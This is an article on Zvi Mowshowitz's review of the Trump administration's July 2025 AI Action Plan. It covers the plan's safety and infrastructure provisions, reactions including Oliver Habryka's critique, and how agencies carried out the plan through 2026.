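# Zvi Mowshowitz's assessment of the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025

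## The Action Plan and what Zvi expected of it

The Trump administration published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July 2025. In it, three senior officials recommend steps that federal agencies could take to speed up AI development, build the data centers and power supply it needs, and spread American AI abroad while keeping advanced chips from China. Donald Trump signed three executive orders on AI the same day.

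Zvi Mowshowitz, who usually goes by his first name, writes a newsletter that includes a long weekly survey of AI news. He thinks that advanced AI may well kill everyone. He means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. He calls people who take this danger seriously "the worried" and people who do not "the unworried". The unworried include many accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with few restrictions. His review, *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, opens with the words "No, seriously" and goes through the plan heading by heading. It appeared within days of the plan's release.

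### From executive order to public comments

Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). The order makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser 180 days to write a plan for achieving this, and left the means almost entirely open.

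The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the work and asked the public for proposals, but officials had already settled the direction. According to the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, which the federal computing-research office NITRD issued for OSTP, the plan was meant to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. Comments closed on 15 March, and the White House (2025) later published more than 10,000 of them. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, counted 755 from organizations. Nearly all of the at least 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about AI companies training models on copyrighted work, a subject the finished plan leaves out.

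### What the companies asked for

Zvi read the AI companies' proposals as they came out in March 2025 and saw little reason in them to hope for a good plan. Of the three large companies he covered, he gave the highest rating to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, but he disliked how firmly it had set aside the risk of human extinction. Given that choice, he called the result a "least you can do" agenda with many thoughtful details.

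Zvi judged OpenAI's submission far more harshly. In *OpenAI #11*, he described it as "full jingoism" from the first paragraph, where the company presented AI as a race that America must win against the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI wanted the federal government to impose no requirements of its own and to shield AI companies from state law through preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. As an example of what it wanted protection from, the company named SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models (the most capable models of their time). Zvi thought the request made no legal sense and went only halfway toward something very radical.

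Two more of OpenAI's requests seemed dishonest to Zvi. OpenAI wanted restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, partly because, it argued, the Chinese government could order the company to alter its models and harm anyone who had built on them. DeepSeek releases open models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, so Zvi answered that nobody in China could alter those copies or collect their users' data. OpenAI also claimed that the race would be "effectively over" if American companies could not train on copyrighted material. Zvi thought the legal position was defensible but the prediction was absurd, because losing some percentage of the training data would not decide the race. He liked several of the practical ideas, including approving power lines faster and digitizing government records.

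The tone bothered Zvi most. He called it "vice signaling", meaning that a company advertises bad character to please an audience that rewards it. The writer John Pressman defended the tone on the grounds that the administration had asked how America could get ahead and stay ahead, so a jingoistic reply simply answered the question. Zvi disagreed. He thought that a company that presents itself as a villain for strategic reasons still tells the public something about itself, and that sending the signal also changes the company.

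Zvi found Google's submission ordinary by comparison and was "modestly disappointed" by it. Google also asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models, and it wanted full immunity when customers misuse its products. Zvi objected to both requests but approved of Google's proposals on energy, permitting and government use of AI. He wrote that most of the submission was normal corporate lobbying and that its suggestions ignored the possibility that AI could end or transform human life.

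He viewed the proposals from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, more favorably. It had asked for research into AI reliability, government capacity to test models for national security dangers, and better enforcement of chip controls. It justified these requests by citing security and competition with authoritarian states, and did not mention extinction. Zvi regretted the omission but still called the proposals "a pretty good list". He had therefore accepted, four months before the plan appeared, that an administration with no interest in extinction risk might adopt useful measures for other reasons.

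### The drafting, and a defeat in the Senate

Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, signed the finished plan with David Sacks, the adviser for AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Dean Ball, a policy writer, did most of the writing. He had joined OSTP only in mid-April, MeriTalk reported. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave after leaving the government, Ball said he had personally "held the pen" for most of the process. That mattered because agencies often want contradictory changes to a draft, and the person holding the pen decides between them.

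Ball said the text was about three-quarters of the way to its final form in late April, a couple of weeks after he arrived, because he had done most of the research before he took the job. He spent the next two and a half months winning over the agencies. Because he feared leaks and delay, he sent each agency only the parts that concerned it. This led to somewhere between 20 and 40 simultaneous negotiations, and he used AI models to predict the agencies' objections. Agencies saw the complete document only at the very end, but Ball said no agency's leadership was surprised by its responsibilities under the plan.

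Ball left on 11 August, less than three weeks after publication. By July 2026 he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

While Ball was negotiating with the agencies, Republicans in Congress were trying to ban states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. They had put the ban, known as the state AI moratorium, into a budget bill with the White House's support. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 at the start of July, three weeks before the plan came out. The proposal had come closer to passing than that margin suggests. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball (2025) recalled that Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had reached a deal on the moratorium and then abandoned it. Zvi recalled that the ban "came close to actually happening". He added that one would call it a strawman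 position if nobody had attempted it.

### What the document contains

Law-firm authors Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) give the plan's length as 28 pages. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counts 23, the number of pages of actual text. The plan has three "pillars" with 30 headings between them.

- **Accelerate AI Innovation** has 15 headings. They cover the removal of regulations, the adoption of AI by business, government and the military, open models, worker training and scientific data. Two concern research that the worried also want. One is interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model and why it gives a particular output. The other is evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves.
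- **Build American AI Infrastructure** has eight, on permits for data centers, the electric grid, chip factories, skilled trades and cybersecurity.
- **Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security** has seven. They range from selling American AI to allies to export controls, the restrictions on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, above all to China. The last two headings deal with testing frontier models for national security risks and with biosecurity.

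The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would do much of the testing. CAISI is the renamed US AI Safety Institute and is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency.

The plan has a short rationale under each heading, followed by a bulleted list of recommended actions. There are more than 90 in all, and most name an agency to lead. Ball explained in *America's AI Action Plan*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional on the day of release, that agencies could carry out the actions over one to three years with their existing money and legal powers. This made the plan quicker to start on but ruled out anything that would need a new law or budget.

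The plan has no legal force. Ball told Statecraft that it is a "should" type of document with no "shalls", and the IAPP classed it as advice with no direct authority over agencies. Agencies can legally ignore its recommendations, so the outcome depends on how much their leaders agree with the plan and how long the White House keeps asking them to follow it. Ball considered the plan harder to implement than to write.

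The three executive orders do bind federal agencies. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* lists them by number:

- Executive Order 14318 speeds up federal permits for data centers.
- Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets two conditions, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for the language models that agencies buy. The order's name for these is the Unbiased AI Principles.
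- Executive Order 14320 promotes exports of American AI in packages that combine chips, models and applications.

### How Zvi read it

Zvi took the headings roughly in order and reduced most of the recommended actions to a line each, with a comment above or below. He quoted a few in full because he thought the wording mattered, including a proposal that the Defense Department arrange priority access to computing power in a national emergency. His summaries make a dense document readable, but they sometimes make a recommendation seem firmer than it is. For instance, the Action Plan asks the Treasury to clarify that "many" AI training programs "may" qualify for a tax benefit, and Zvi left out both "many" and "may."

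Zvi also separated what he called the substance, meaning the actions the plan recommends, from its rhetoric. He wrote that he did his best to ignore "all the potshots" wherever they had no bearing on the contents. In the section on exports, for example, he declined to repeat his long-running argument with Sacks over the "American technological stack", although he regarded many of Sacks's arguments as nonsense. He asked instead what the government would do, which was to invite companies to propose export packages. He thought the concept confused, because a customer can run American models on other chips and other models on American chips. But he had no objection in principle if the proposal amounted to selling chips to allies under security rules, and he concluded that the confusion was not especially frightening.

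This reading was more generous than the one he gave OpenAI in March, when he treated its language as evidence about the company and refused to excuse it as what the audience demanded. He mostly set aside the White House's language, at least in this first review.

Zvi judged the plan by what this administration could have been brought to approve. He thought it a glaring omission that the plan offered nothing on solar and wind power, and another that it did not propose to bring in skilled workers through immigration. Both times he added that the people who wrote it lacked the influence to change the administration's position. He expects government worker retraining programs to achieve very little, but wrote that retraining was "still cheap to try". As he acknowledged when he wrote that reality does not grade on a curve, a plan can do well by this standard and still fall far short of what he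 believes the situation requires.

Mowshowitz judged the plan insufficient but helpful. He had been "very worried this would be net destructive", but he found many good ideas in it, including several he had not expected. People he consulted told him the detail showed that its authors knew what they were doing. He found it hard to imagine a much better plan getting past the officials who had to approve it, and he thanked Ball by name. His main complaints about the substance were the plan's omissions and actions that were too weak to achieve their stated purpose.

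Only two of the provisions themselves worried Mowshowitz. One was the instruction to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "ideological bias", because the government might use this to impose a bias of its own. The other was the proposal to steer federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, because officials could stretch "burdensome" to cover almost any state law on AI.

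## The safety provisions Zvi praised, and what he found missing

Several of the proposals Zvi had not expected concern safety. They cover research into how models work, evaluations, government tests of frontier models, responses to AI incidents, and biosecurity. The plan justifies them on grounds of reliability and national security, and Zvi was content with that. He argued that nobody can deploy a system they cannot rely on, so it is common sense to spend "vastly more" on evaluations and on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), even for someone whose only fear is losing the race.

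Much of the evidence on what agencies did next comes from *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, that covers events up to 27 August 2026.

### Interpretability, control and robustness

The plan asks the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, to lead a program on AI interpretability, control and robustness with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Control means keeping an AI system within the limits its operators set, and robustness means that the system keeps working when someone feeds it inputs designed to make it fail. Interpretability means understanding why a model produced a specific output. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), engineers often cannot explain this, which makes AI hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. Agencies would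 also give the three subjects priority in the government's next AI research strategy and organize a hackathon in which academics look for flaws in AI systems.

Zvi was "pleasantly surprised to see this here at all". He declined to say more, except that he was glad the AI Action Plan treats this work as vital to winning the race, although he thinks the most likely winners are the AIs themselves.

The Wilson Center does not discuss the DARPA program or the hackathon, and it is unclear how far either has progressed.

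### The evaluations ecosystem

Under this heading, NIST and CAISI would write guidelines to help federal agencies test AI systems for their own purposes. CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. The Department of Energy and the NSF would fund testbeds, which are secure real-world settings where researchers can try out new systems. The Commerce Department would gather companies and researchers to find better metrics that "promote the development of AI".

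An old worry about evaluations is that a test of how well a model does something also gives its developers a target to improve against, so work meant for safety can end up speeding up capabilities. Zvi accepted that evaluations are "highly dual use" and saw an advantage in this, because their benefit to capabilities helps persuade people who care only about progress to support them. He called the whole list "good stuff". An accelerationist could support the provision for this reason, but Zvi did not try to show that evaluations do more for safety than for capabilities.

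The Wilson Center found that the NSF had funded testbeds in fields including agriculture, transportation, disaster response and wireless systems. In July 2026 NIST announced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the platform will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas.

### CAISI's tests of frontier models

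The plan puts CAISI in charge of testing frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the companies that build them. The tests would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI would also examine models from adversary countries for backdoors (hidden features that could let an outsider manipulate a system) and compare their abilities with those of American models. Under a separate heading on free speech, the plan asks CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

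Zvi called the testing provision excellent, even though he thought the stated concerns left out the most important dangers. He welcomed the study of Chinese models but wanted CAISI to examine their behavior in general, not only propaganda. He also asked how the government would ensure it tested models before their release, and what it would do if it found a problem.

Kratsios soon described a narrower role for CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute. According to a summary of his remarks by the analyst Peter Wildeford, it would focus on metrology, the science of measurement, developing technical standards for evaluating models and leaving aside vague notions of "safety". Zvi agreed that this work was useful and that CAISI might do it well. But he objected that dismissing the most important safety questions as vague rules them out from the start, because officials will then treat whatever they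 cannot measure as unreal. Evaluators can measure whether a model finds flaws in software, for example, but they have no comparable test of whether people could keep control of a system much smarter than they are.

CAISI's published work is mostly measurement of the kind Kratsios described. By August 2026 it had published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with Britain's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center counted this work as one of the plan's clearer successes, but could not tell from the public record whether agencies use the findings when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure.

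#### Testing before release

CAISI tests models before release when their developers agree. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so evaluators can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. NIST wrote that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements" and mentioned no power to delay a release.

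Trump set up a second, partly overlapping system with an executive order on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (CNAS, 2026) gives the order's text with comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

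Researchers at CNAS found several gaps. James Sanders pointed out that the order covers only cyber risks and leaves out biological ones. It also covers only models that a company plans to release, so a developer could use a dangerous model for its own research without offering it for testing. Daniel Remler called it "a mystery" that CAISI, given its experience, was not at least co-leading the work. Michelle Nie noted that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days for testing. Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, reportedly persuaded Trump to withdraw that draft because it would slow the race with China.

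A White House official told Semafor that agencies had finished the detailed framework by the deadline of 1 August (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it more than a month later. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it. Semafor noted that companies that officials had not briefed would have to decide whether to join the program without having seen its terms.

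#### What happens after a dangerous finding

In June 2026, the government restricted several models using export controls, a tool that the plan had intended for other purposes. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5, which is especially good at finding flaws in software, and Fable 5, which the company presented as a safer version. According to the Wilson Center, Anthropic's partners then reported jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The administration responded by barring foreign nationals from using the models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic disabled both for all customers.

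*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed offline. On the same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration, at the administration's request, but that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The article also quotes objections. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that political appointees were choosing who got access without any law or process. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, had reviewed an analysis of the research on Fable and found no risks beyond those already posed by other publicly available models.

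Dean Ball also opposed the restrictions, calling the situation "a bad state of affairs" in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted. He argued that every week of delay is expensive because developers earn back much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. He added that investors are paying for data centers on the assumption that American companies can sell AI worldwide. Ball was working for OpenAI by July and so had an interest in the outcome, but his argument applies to any developer.

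In July the administration went further and began dictating which companies could use the newest frontier models, according to two people quoted in the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided this themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

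These events only partly answer Zvi's question about what the government would do. The government can hold back a model in practice, even though the June order disclaims any licensing power. But it acted against Anthropic on reports from the company's partners, after the models were on sale. It has published no rule stating which test result leads to which restriction.

CAISI was in a weaker position by November 2026. The administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about its independence. The center also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Without published results,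 outsiders cannot check how thorough its tests are or whether anyone acts on them.

#### The outside audits

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump that adds a check by private auditors. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

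The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

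The companies will hire the auditors themselves. The day before the signing, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complained that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the developers or by vendors they select. The accord leaves that arrangement largely in place. None of the dated commitments requires a company to withhold a model that an auditor considers dangerous.

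### AI incidents

The plan would prepare emergency teams to respond when AI systems fail. NIST, including CAISI, would work with industry to add AI to the standards, response frameworks and equipment those teams use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would revise the playbooks federal agencies follow after a cyberattack, requiring agencies' security chiefs to consult their chief AI officers and, where appropriate, CAISI. The Defense Department, Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would encourage people to share information about weaknesses in AI systems.

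Zvi liked the idea but doubted that these first steps would be enough even for the practical problems the plan was meant to address. He wanted the government to prepare for a much wider range of very serious incidents.

It is unclear whether CISA has revised its playbooks. Trump's June order created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the White House launched in July. Agencies and companies use it to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. It should help defenders fix flaws before attackers use AI to exploit them, but responding when an AI system itself goes wrong is a different task. CISA also has fewer people for either job. Nie at CNAS reported that it had lost about a third of its workforce since 2025 and that the administration wanted to cut its funding by a further $707 million.

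### Biosecurity

Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone could use it to build a dangerous pathogen. A careful supplier compares each order with the sequences of known threats and checks who the customer is. The plan would require every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers that do both. Enforcement mechanisms would replace "voluntary attestation", under which suppliers just declare that they comply. The OSTP would also bring companies and officials together to create a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, because a buyer whom one company turns away can otherwise try another.

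Zvi considers biological attack the biggest practical danger in the near term. He answered his own question about whether the proposed actions were sufficient with "Oh, hell no", but he thought they would be very helpful.

The Wilson Center found little sign of the plan's screening measures by late August 2026. A 2024 framework already required recipients of federal life-sciences money to use suppliers that attest to screening, and the plan had set out to replace that attestation with enforced requirements. The audit found no government-wide replacement with the enforcement the plan had asked for, and no system for sharing customer data. The Wilson Center acknowledged that some work may not be public, but on the evidence available by then, the government was still relying on attestation.

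### Open-weight models and small businesses

The plan calls for the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, which are numerical values set during training. Zvi could not tell whether this meant helping small firms use AI at all, which he supported, or steering them away from closed models, which he thought would be a mistake.

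His first reason was that most small businesses would do better with closed models because those are better products. His second was that Chinese developers are far more competitive in open models than in closed ones, so a firm that gives up OpenAI, Google or Anthropic might later switch to DeepSeek or Kimi. He also rejected the plan's hope for open models "founded on American values", because once a developer releases the weights, anyone can change the model's values or remove its protections against misuse.

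He had no such doubts about the proposals under the same heading to give researchers more computing power. The Wilson Center reported that a national program for this purpose had supported more than 600 research teams. The government had not created the market the plan described, where startups and academics could buy computing time without long contracts.

### Energy, workers and research money

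Zvi objected to the absence of solar and wind from the plan's energy section. He also thought the plan mainly proposed to connect existing power sources and contained too little about building new ones. The new sources it endorses are advanced geothermal, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion. Zvi liked all three but questioned how serious the government was, especially about fission. Trump had signed four orders to reform the nuclear regulator, but it had 18 months to rewrite its rules, and Zvi saw no subsidies that would let the industry build enough reactors to bring costs down. He expected the future to depend on solar power for some time and considered the neglect of battery storage as serious as the neglect of solar. He wrote that critics who speak of "handing over the future to China" exaggerate, but perhaps not by much.

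Most of the later work on the grid has also focused on existing networks. The Department of Energy has offered about $1.9 billion for transmission upgrades such as reconductoring, which replaces the wires on existing lines with ones that carry more power. Federal regulators have ordered the six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers. The Wilson Center found no evidence so far of new transmission capacity or faster connections.

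The plan relies on training and apprenticeships to supply skilled workers. Zvi liked apprenticeships, but he thought the obvious solution was to admit more skilled immigrants, and the administration was doing the reverse. He argued that this policy hurts the American workers it is meant to protect, because they gain more from the country's success than from having a few jobs reserved for them.

The plan also calls for investment in new approaches to AI and in science that uses AI. Zvi asked how the government could be serious about this while making "giant cuts" to universities and scientific research. The NSF has since announced a $400 million network of automated laboratories, with $380 million coming from its own budget. The network carries out one of the plan's recommendations, but Zvi objected to the cuts elsewhere.

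### Data centers for secrets, and the lack of teeth

Zvi's review does not discuss one section of the plan that bears on safety. That section asks the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST to write standards for data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. Such standards could also help protect the models inside from theft. According to the Wilson Center, NIST has published an initial draft on security gaps in AI data centers that includes basic recommendations.

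Zvi's general complaint about enforcement appears most fully under a neighboring heading, on "secure by design" AI systems. The plan recommends that the Defense Department continue to refine its AI frameworks and that the intelligence agencies publish a standard. Zvi asked whether anyone would follow that standard, particularly those who most needed to. He thought much of the plan likewise pointed in a helpful direction, but he doubted its effect, especially if AGI might arrive as early as 2028.

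The Wilson Center's totals partly support this view. It counted 103 recommendations, of which the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the auditors could not verify the other 33 from public evidence. Agencies had done better on recommendations they could meet by issuing a document than on those that required construction, new money or the agreement of companies and foreign governments.

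## Reactions to the plan and the dispute over its race framing

The plan pleased people who rarely agree about AI. Beff Jezos, the online persona of the founder of effective accelerationism, told Dean Ball that he had dropped his crown, internet slang for high praise. Elon Musk's company xAI welcomed the removal of regulatory barriers, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also approved. The day after publication, the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected dozens of endorsements, some from groups with only a distant interest in AI, such as the trade association American Beverage. The Oil and Gas Workers Association wrote "Demand = Drilling", expecting data centers to need more natural gas.

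Readers concerned with AI safety were nearly as positive. Anthropic called the plan's attention to misuse and future risks "appropriate and excellent". *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported that almost everyone its writer spoke to that week was pleasantly surprised by the plan, which he had expected to ignore AI's risks. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, stressed how much competent work had gone into the plan. Daniel Eth, who researches AI governance, also liked many of the proposals but was disappointed that the plan did not mention AGI.

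Some supporters of fast development also worried about powerful AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) called the plan "a breath of fresh air" after Biden's executive order. The think tank also considered it plausible that extremely powerful, autonomous AI would emerge within 18 months, and did not think companies should be free to withhold or delay safety information.

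Zvi gave three reasons for the agreement. First, the worried cared mostly about what the government would do, while many of the unworried cared about the tone, and the plan combined responsible actions with a defiant tone. Second, the worried had lowered their expectations of this administration so far that almost everyone agreed on the next steps: more power and chips, wider use of AI, a more capable government and strong export controls. Chip sales were the main exception, and he thought the plan largely avoided them. Third, he thought the plan was competent, which he expected people on any side to appreciate.

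If the first explanation is right that the unworried respond mainly to the tone, and many of the officials who will carry out the plan are unworried, then the tone may shape what they do. Zvi did not pursue this in his review.

A few readers dissented. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, saw some good proposals but complained that the plan was not a serious response to what David Sacks himself had called a "potential successor species". He contrasted it with the Manhattan Project, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and Operation Warp Speed, the accelerated Covid vaccine program. Zvi accepted that most of the precautions lacked urgency, but thought the authors had done what they could.

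Kelly and Martin argued in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* that the plan adds to the danger from AGI, and that the possibility of an existential threat is reason enough for global governance of frontier research. The free-market National Taxpayers Union objected in *The New U.S. AI Action Plan's Missed Opportunity* that the plan leaned toward industrial strategy instead of well-designed regulation.

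### The race and the missing words

CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces the plan's introduction with comments by CNAS researchers. The introduction opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It says the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compares this contest to the space race and promises that victory "will usher in a new golden age of human flourishing", with AI bringing an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once.

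Zvi called this "Full Racing Mindset" and objected to the certainty: "Not can. Will." He wrote that the opening allowed for no downside risks at all, which is true of its first two paragraphs but not of the whole introduction. In a later passage, the government commits to prevent the theft and misuse of AI and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks", which it says will take constant vigilance, but it does not specify those risks.

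The plan never mentions AGI, superintelligence or the possibility that people could lose control of AI, under any name. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Transformer that this was a "missed opportunity". Zvi saw no contradiction in the plan comparing AI to the industrial revolution while leaving out AGI, since he thought AI would matter that much even if AGI never came. He also believed that the plan's authors were preparing for AGI as well as they could without admitting it, but he offered no direct evidence. A reader replied that a plan meant to prepare for AGI would have dealt with companies' legal liability.

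The administration has since adopted one of the missing words, but with a different meaning. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November. The name now covers even the simplest chatbot, so its use does not show that the government has accepted the dangers Zvi had in mind.

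At first Zvi was willing to accept a good deal of optimism. He compared humanity to startup founders, who know that about 90% of startups fail but have to believe in their own to have a chance. He argued that a government should take much the same precautions whether it put the odds of a good outcome at 90% or 10%. Officials could therefore talk as hopefully as they liked, provided they took those precautions.

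### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, commented on the copy of the review posted there. He called the plan "close to the worst piece of policy work I've seen". He read it as a call to mobilize the whole economy to race toward the most powerful AI systems available, and he thought doing this competently only made it worse. He imagined working at a think tank that tries to prevent nuclear war when the government announces that it will triple its nuclear stockpile, and his colleagues praise the announcement because it also mentions iodine supplements against fallout.

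He mainly argued that "the rhetoric is the central substance" of the plan, so Zvi had set aside the part most likely to have an effect. He reasoned that the plan's recommendations, unlike the wording of a law, do not bind agencies, and that most are vague. Officials must therefore decide what each one means and which to pursue, and will look to the plan's overall message for guidance. They can quietly drop a recommendation that conflicts with that message and add new measures that fit it.

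Zvi answered that the rhetoric was terrible but not as bad as he had expected. He did not think the proposals came close to full economic mobilization. He also did not see how the plan, including its language, made an international treaty less likely than it had been a week earlier. He repeated that this administration was unlikely to have approved a better plan.

Habryka thought this last answer changed the meaning of "good". He would have accepted a review that called the plan terrible but better than anything else this administration was likely to produce. But Zvi had called it a good plan with hardly any caveats, and few readers would take that to mean only that it was less destructive than the alternatives. Habryka could also easily imagine a better plan. He pointed out that the administration liked to present itself as a peacemaker, so it could have called an AI race reckless and prioritized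 diplomacy to prevent one. He would have preferred even a plan that mostly ignored powerful AI to one that promised enormous rewards to whoever built it first.

Zvi had also claimed that the plan's substance was good, so Habryka went through all 30 headings. He rated about half of them bad, including the export program, though he was unsure about that one. He praised control research, incident response and scientific datasets, and thought the government's own use of AI might be the plan's best item because it could lead to better decisions. But he considered most of the good items minor.

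Habryka considered bringing chip manufacturing back to the United States the worst item on his list. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, and he saw this bottleneck as the best hope of enforcing a future agreement to slow or pause AI. Building more factories would weaken it. Zvi, however, called for "a much bigger push" on American chip factories because they could shift the strategic balance. They disagreed about more than tone, since Zvi took the race as given and asked what would help within it, while Habryka wanted to keep open the possibility of ending it.

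Habryka expected officials to drop many of the good provisions and add more bad ones. So far he has been only partly right. Little has come of the plan's DNA screening measures, but the government has become more involved in testing and restricting frontier models than the plan proposed.

Another commenter doubted that the plan was competent even by accelerationist standards, because the rest of the administration was working against it on energy, chips, science, skilled workers and allies. Zvi replied that the plan's authors had no power over those policies. Habryka agreed that the plan might fail for such reasons and found that somewhat comforting.

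### Zvi's correction

The two men also talked privately, and Zvi then conceded part of the argument. He wrote that he should have emphasized more how terrible he found the rhetoric and the administration's overall direction. Few people would see a change to the original post, so he planned to address the subject in his newsletter.

One commenter urged Zvi not to judge Trump's language, arguing that countless people already were and that another verdict would change no votes. The commenter found Zvi more useful when he explained the plan's instructions to agencies and identified experts with workable ideas. The commenter also argued that people worried about AI had almost no political capital in Washington, so any concession to safety was a success, and taking sides could prevent the next one.

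Zvi revised his assessment in *The Week in AI Governance*, in a section headed "Good Marginal Proposals But Terrible Rhetoric". He would still have been happy to see most of the proposals carried out, but he now accepted that the rhetoric might matter more. In his earlier exchange with Habryka, he had denied that the rhetoric made international cooperation harder. He now wrote that the proposals did not make it harder, but that the rhetoric was "a completely different story".

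His example was an editorial in the *Wall Street Journal*. He called the plan's proposals on open models "almost reasonable", but he read the editorial as saying that nothing matters except beating China. It noted that restricting renewable energy and skilled immigration would hinder that goal, but it mentioned no other risks and dismissed any cooperation.

Zvi also worried that officials might take praise like his for particular proposals as support for the race, or as agreement that the plan was sufficient and that nobody needed to discuss what it left out. The White House's collection of endorsements suggests that he had reason to worry. The White House quoted Anthropic's welcome at length but cut the passages in which the company asked for mandatory transparency about safety testing and opposed the sale of certain chips to China. It kept a closing sentence in which Anthropic asked for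 attention to catastrophic risks and strong export controls.

Zvi also saw the remarks in which Kratsios narrowed CAISI's role as an early test of which part of the plan would guide policy. According to Wildeford's summary, Kratsios called Biden's approach "fear-driven" and "manically obsessed" with hypothetical risks. Zvi thought officials could insult the previous administration this way and still take sensible precautions, as he believed the plan did. But they could also come to treat every precaution as fear, and he expected them to drift that way unless they deliberately tried not to.

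Mowshowitz still offered to accept optimistic language in exchange for the necessary actions. He objected to language that dismissed the most important dangers altogether, because then nobody would have a reason to act.

### Winning as market share

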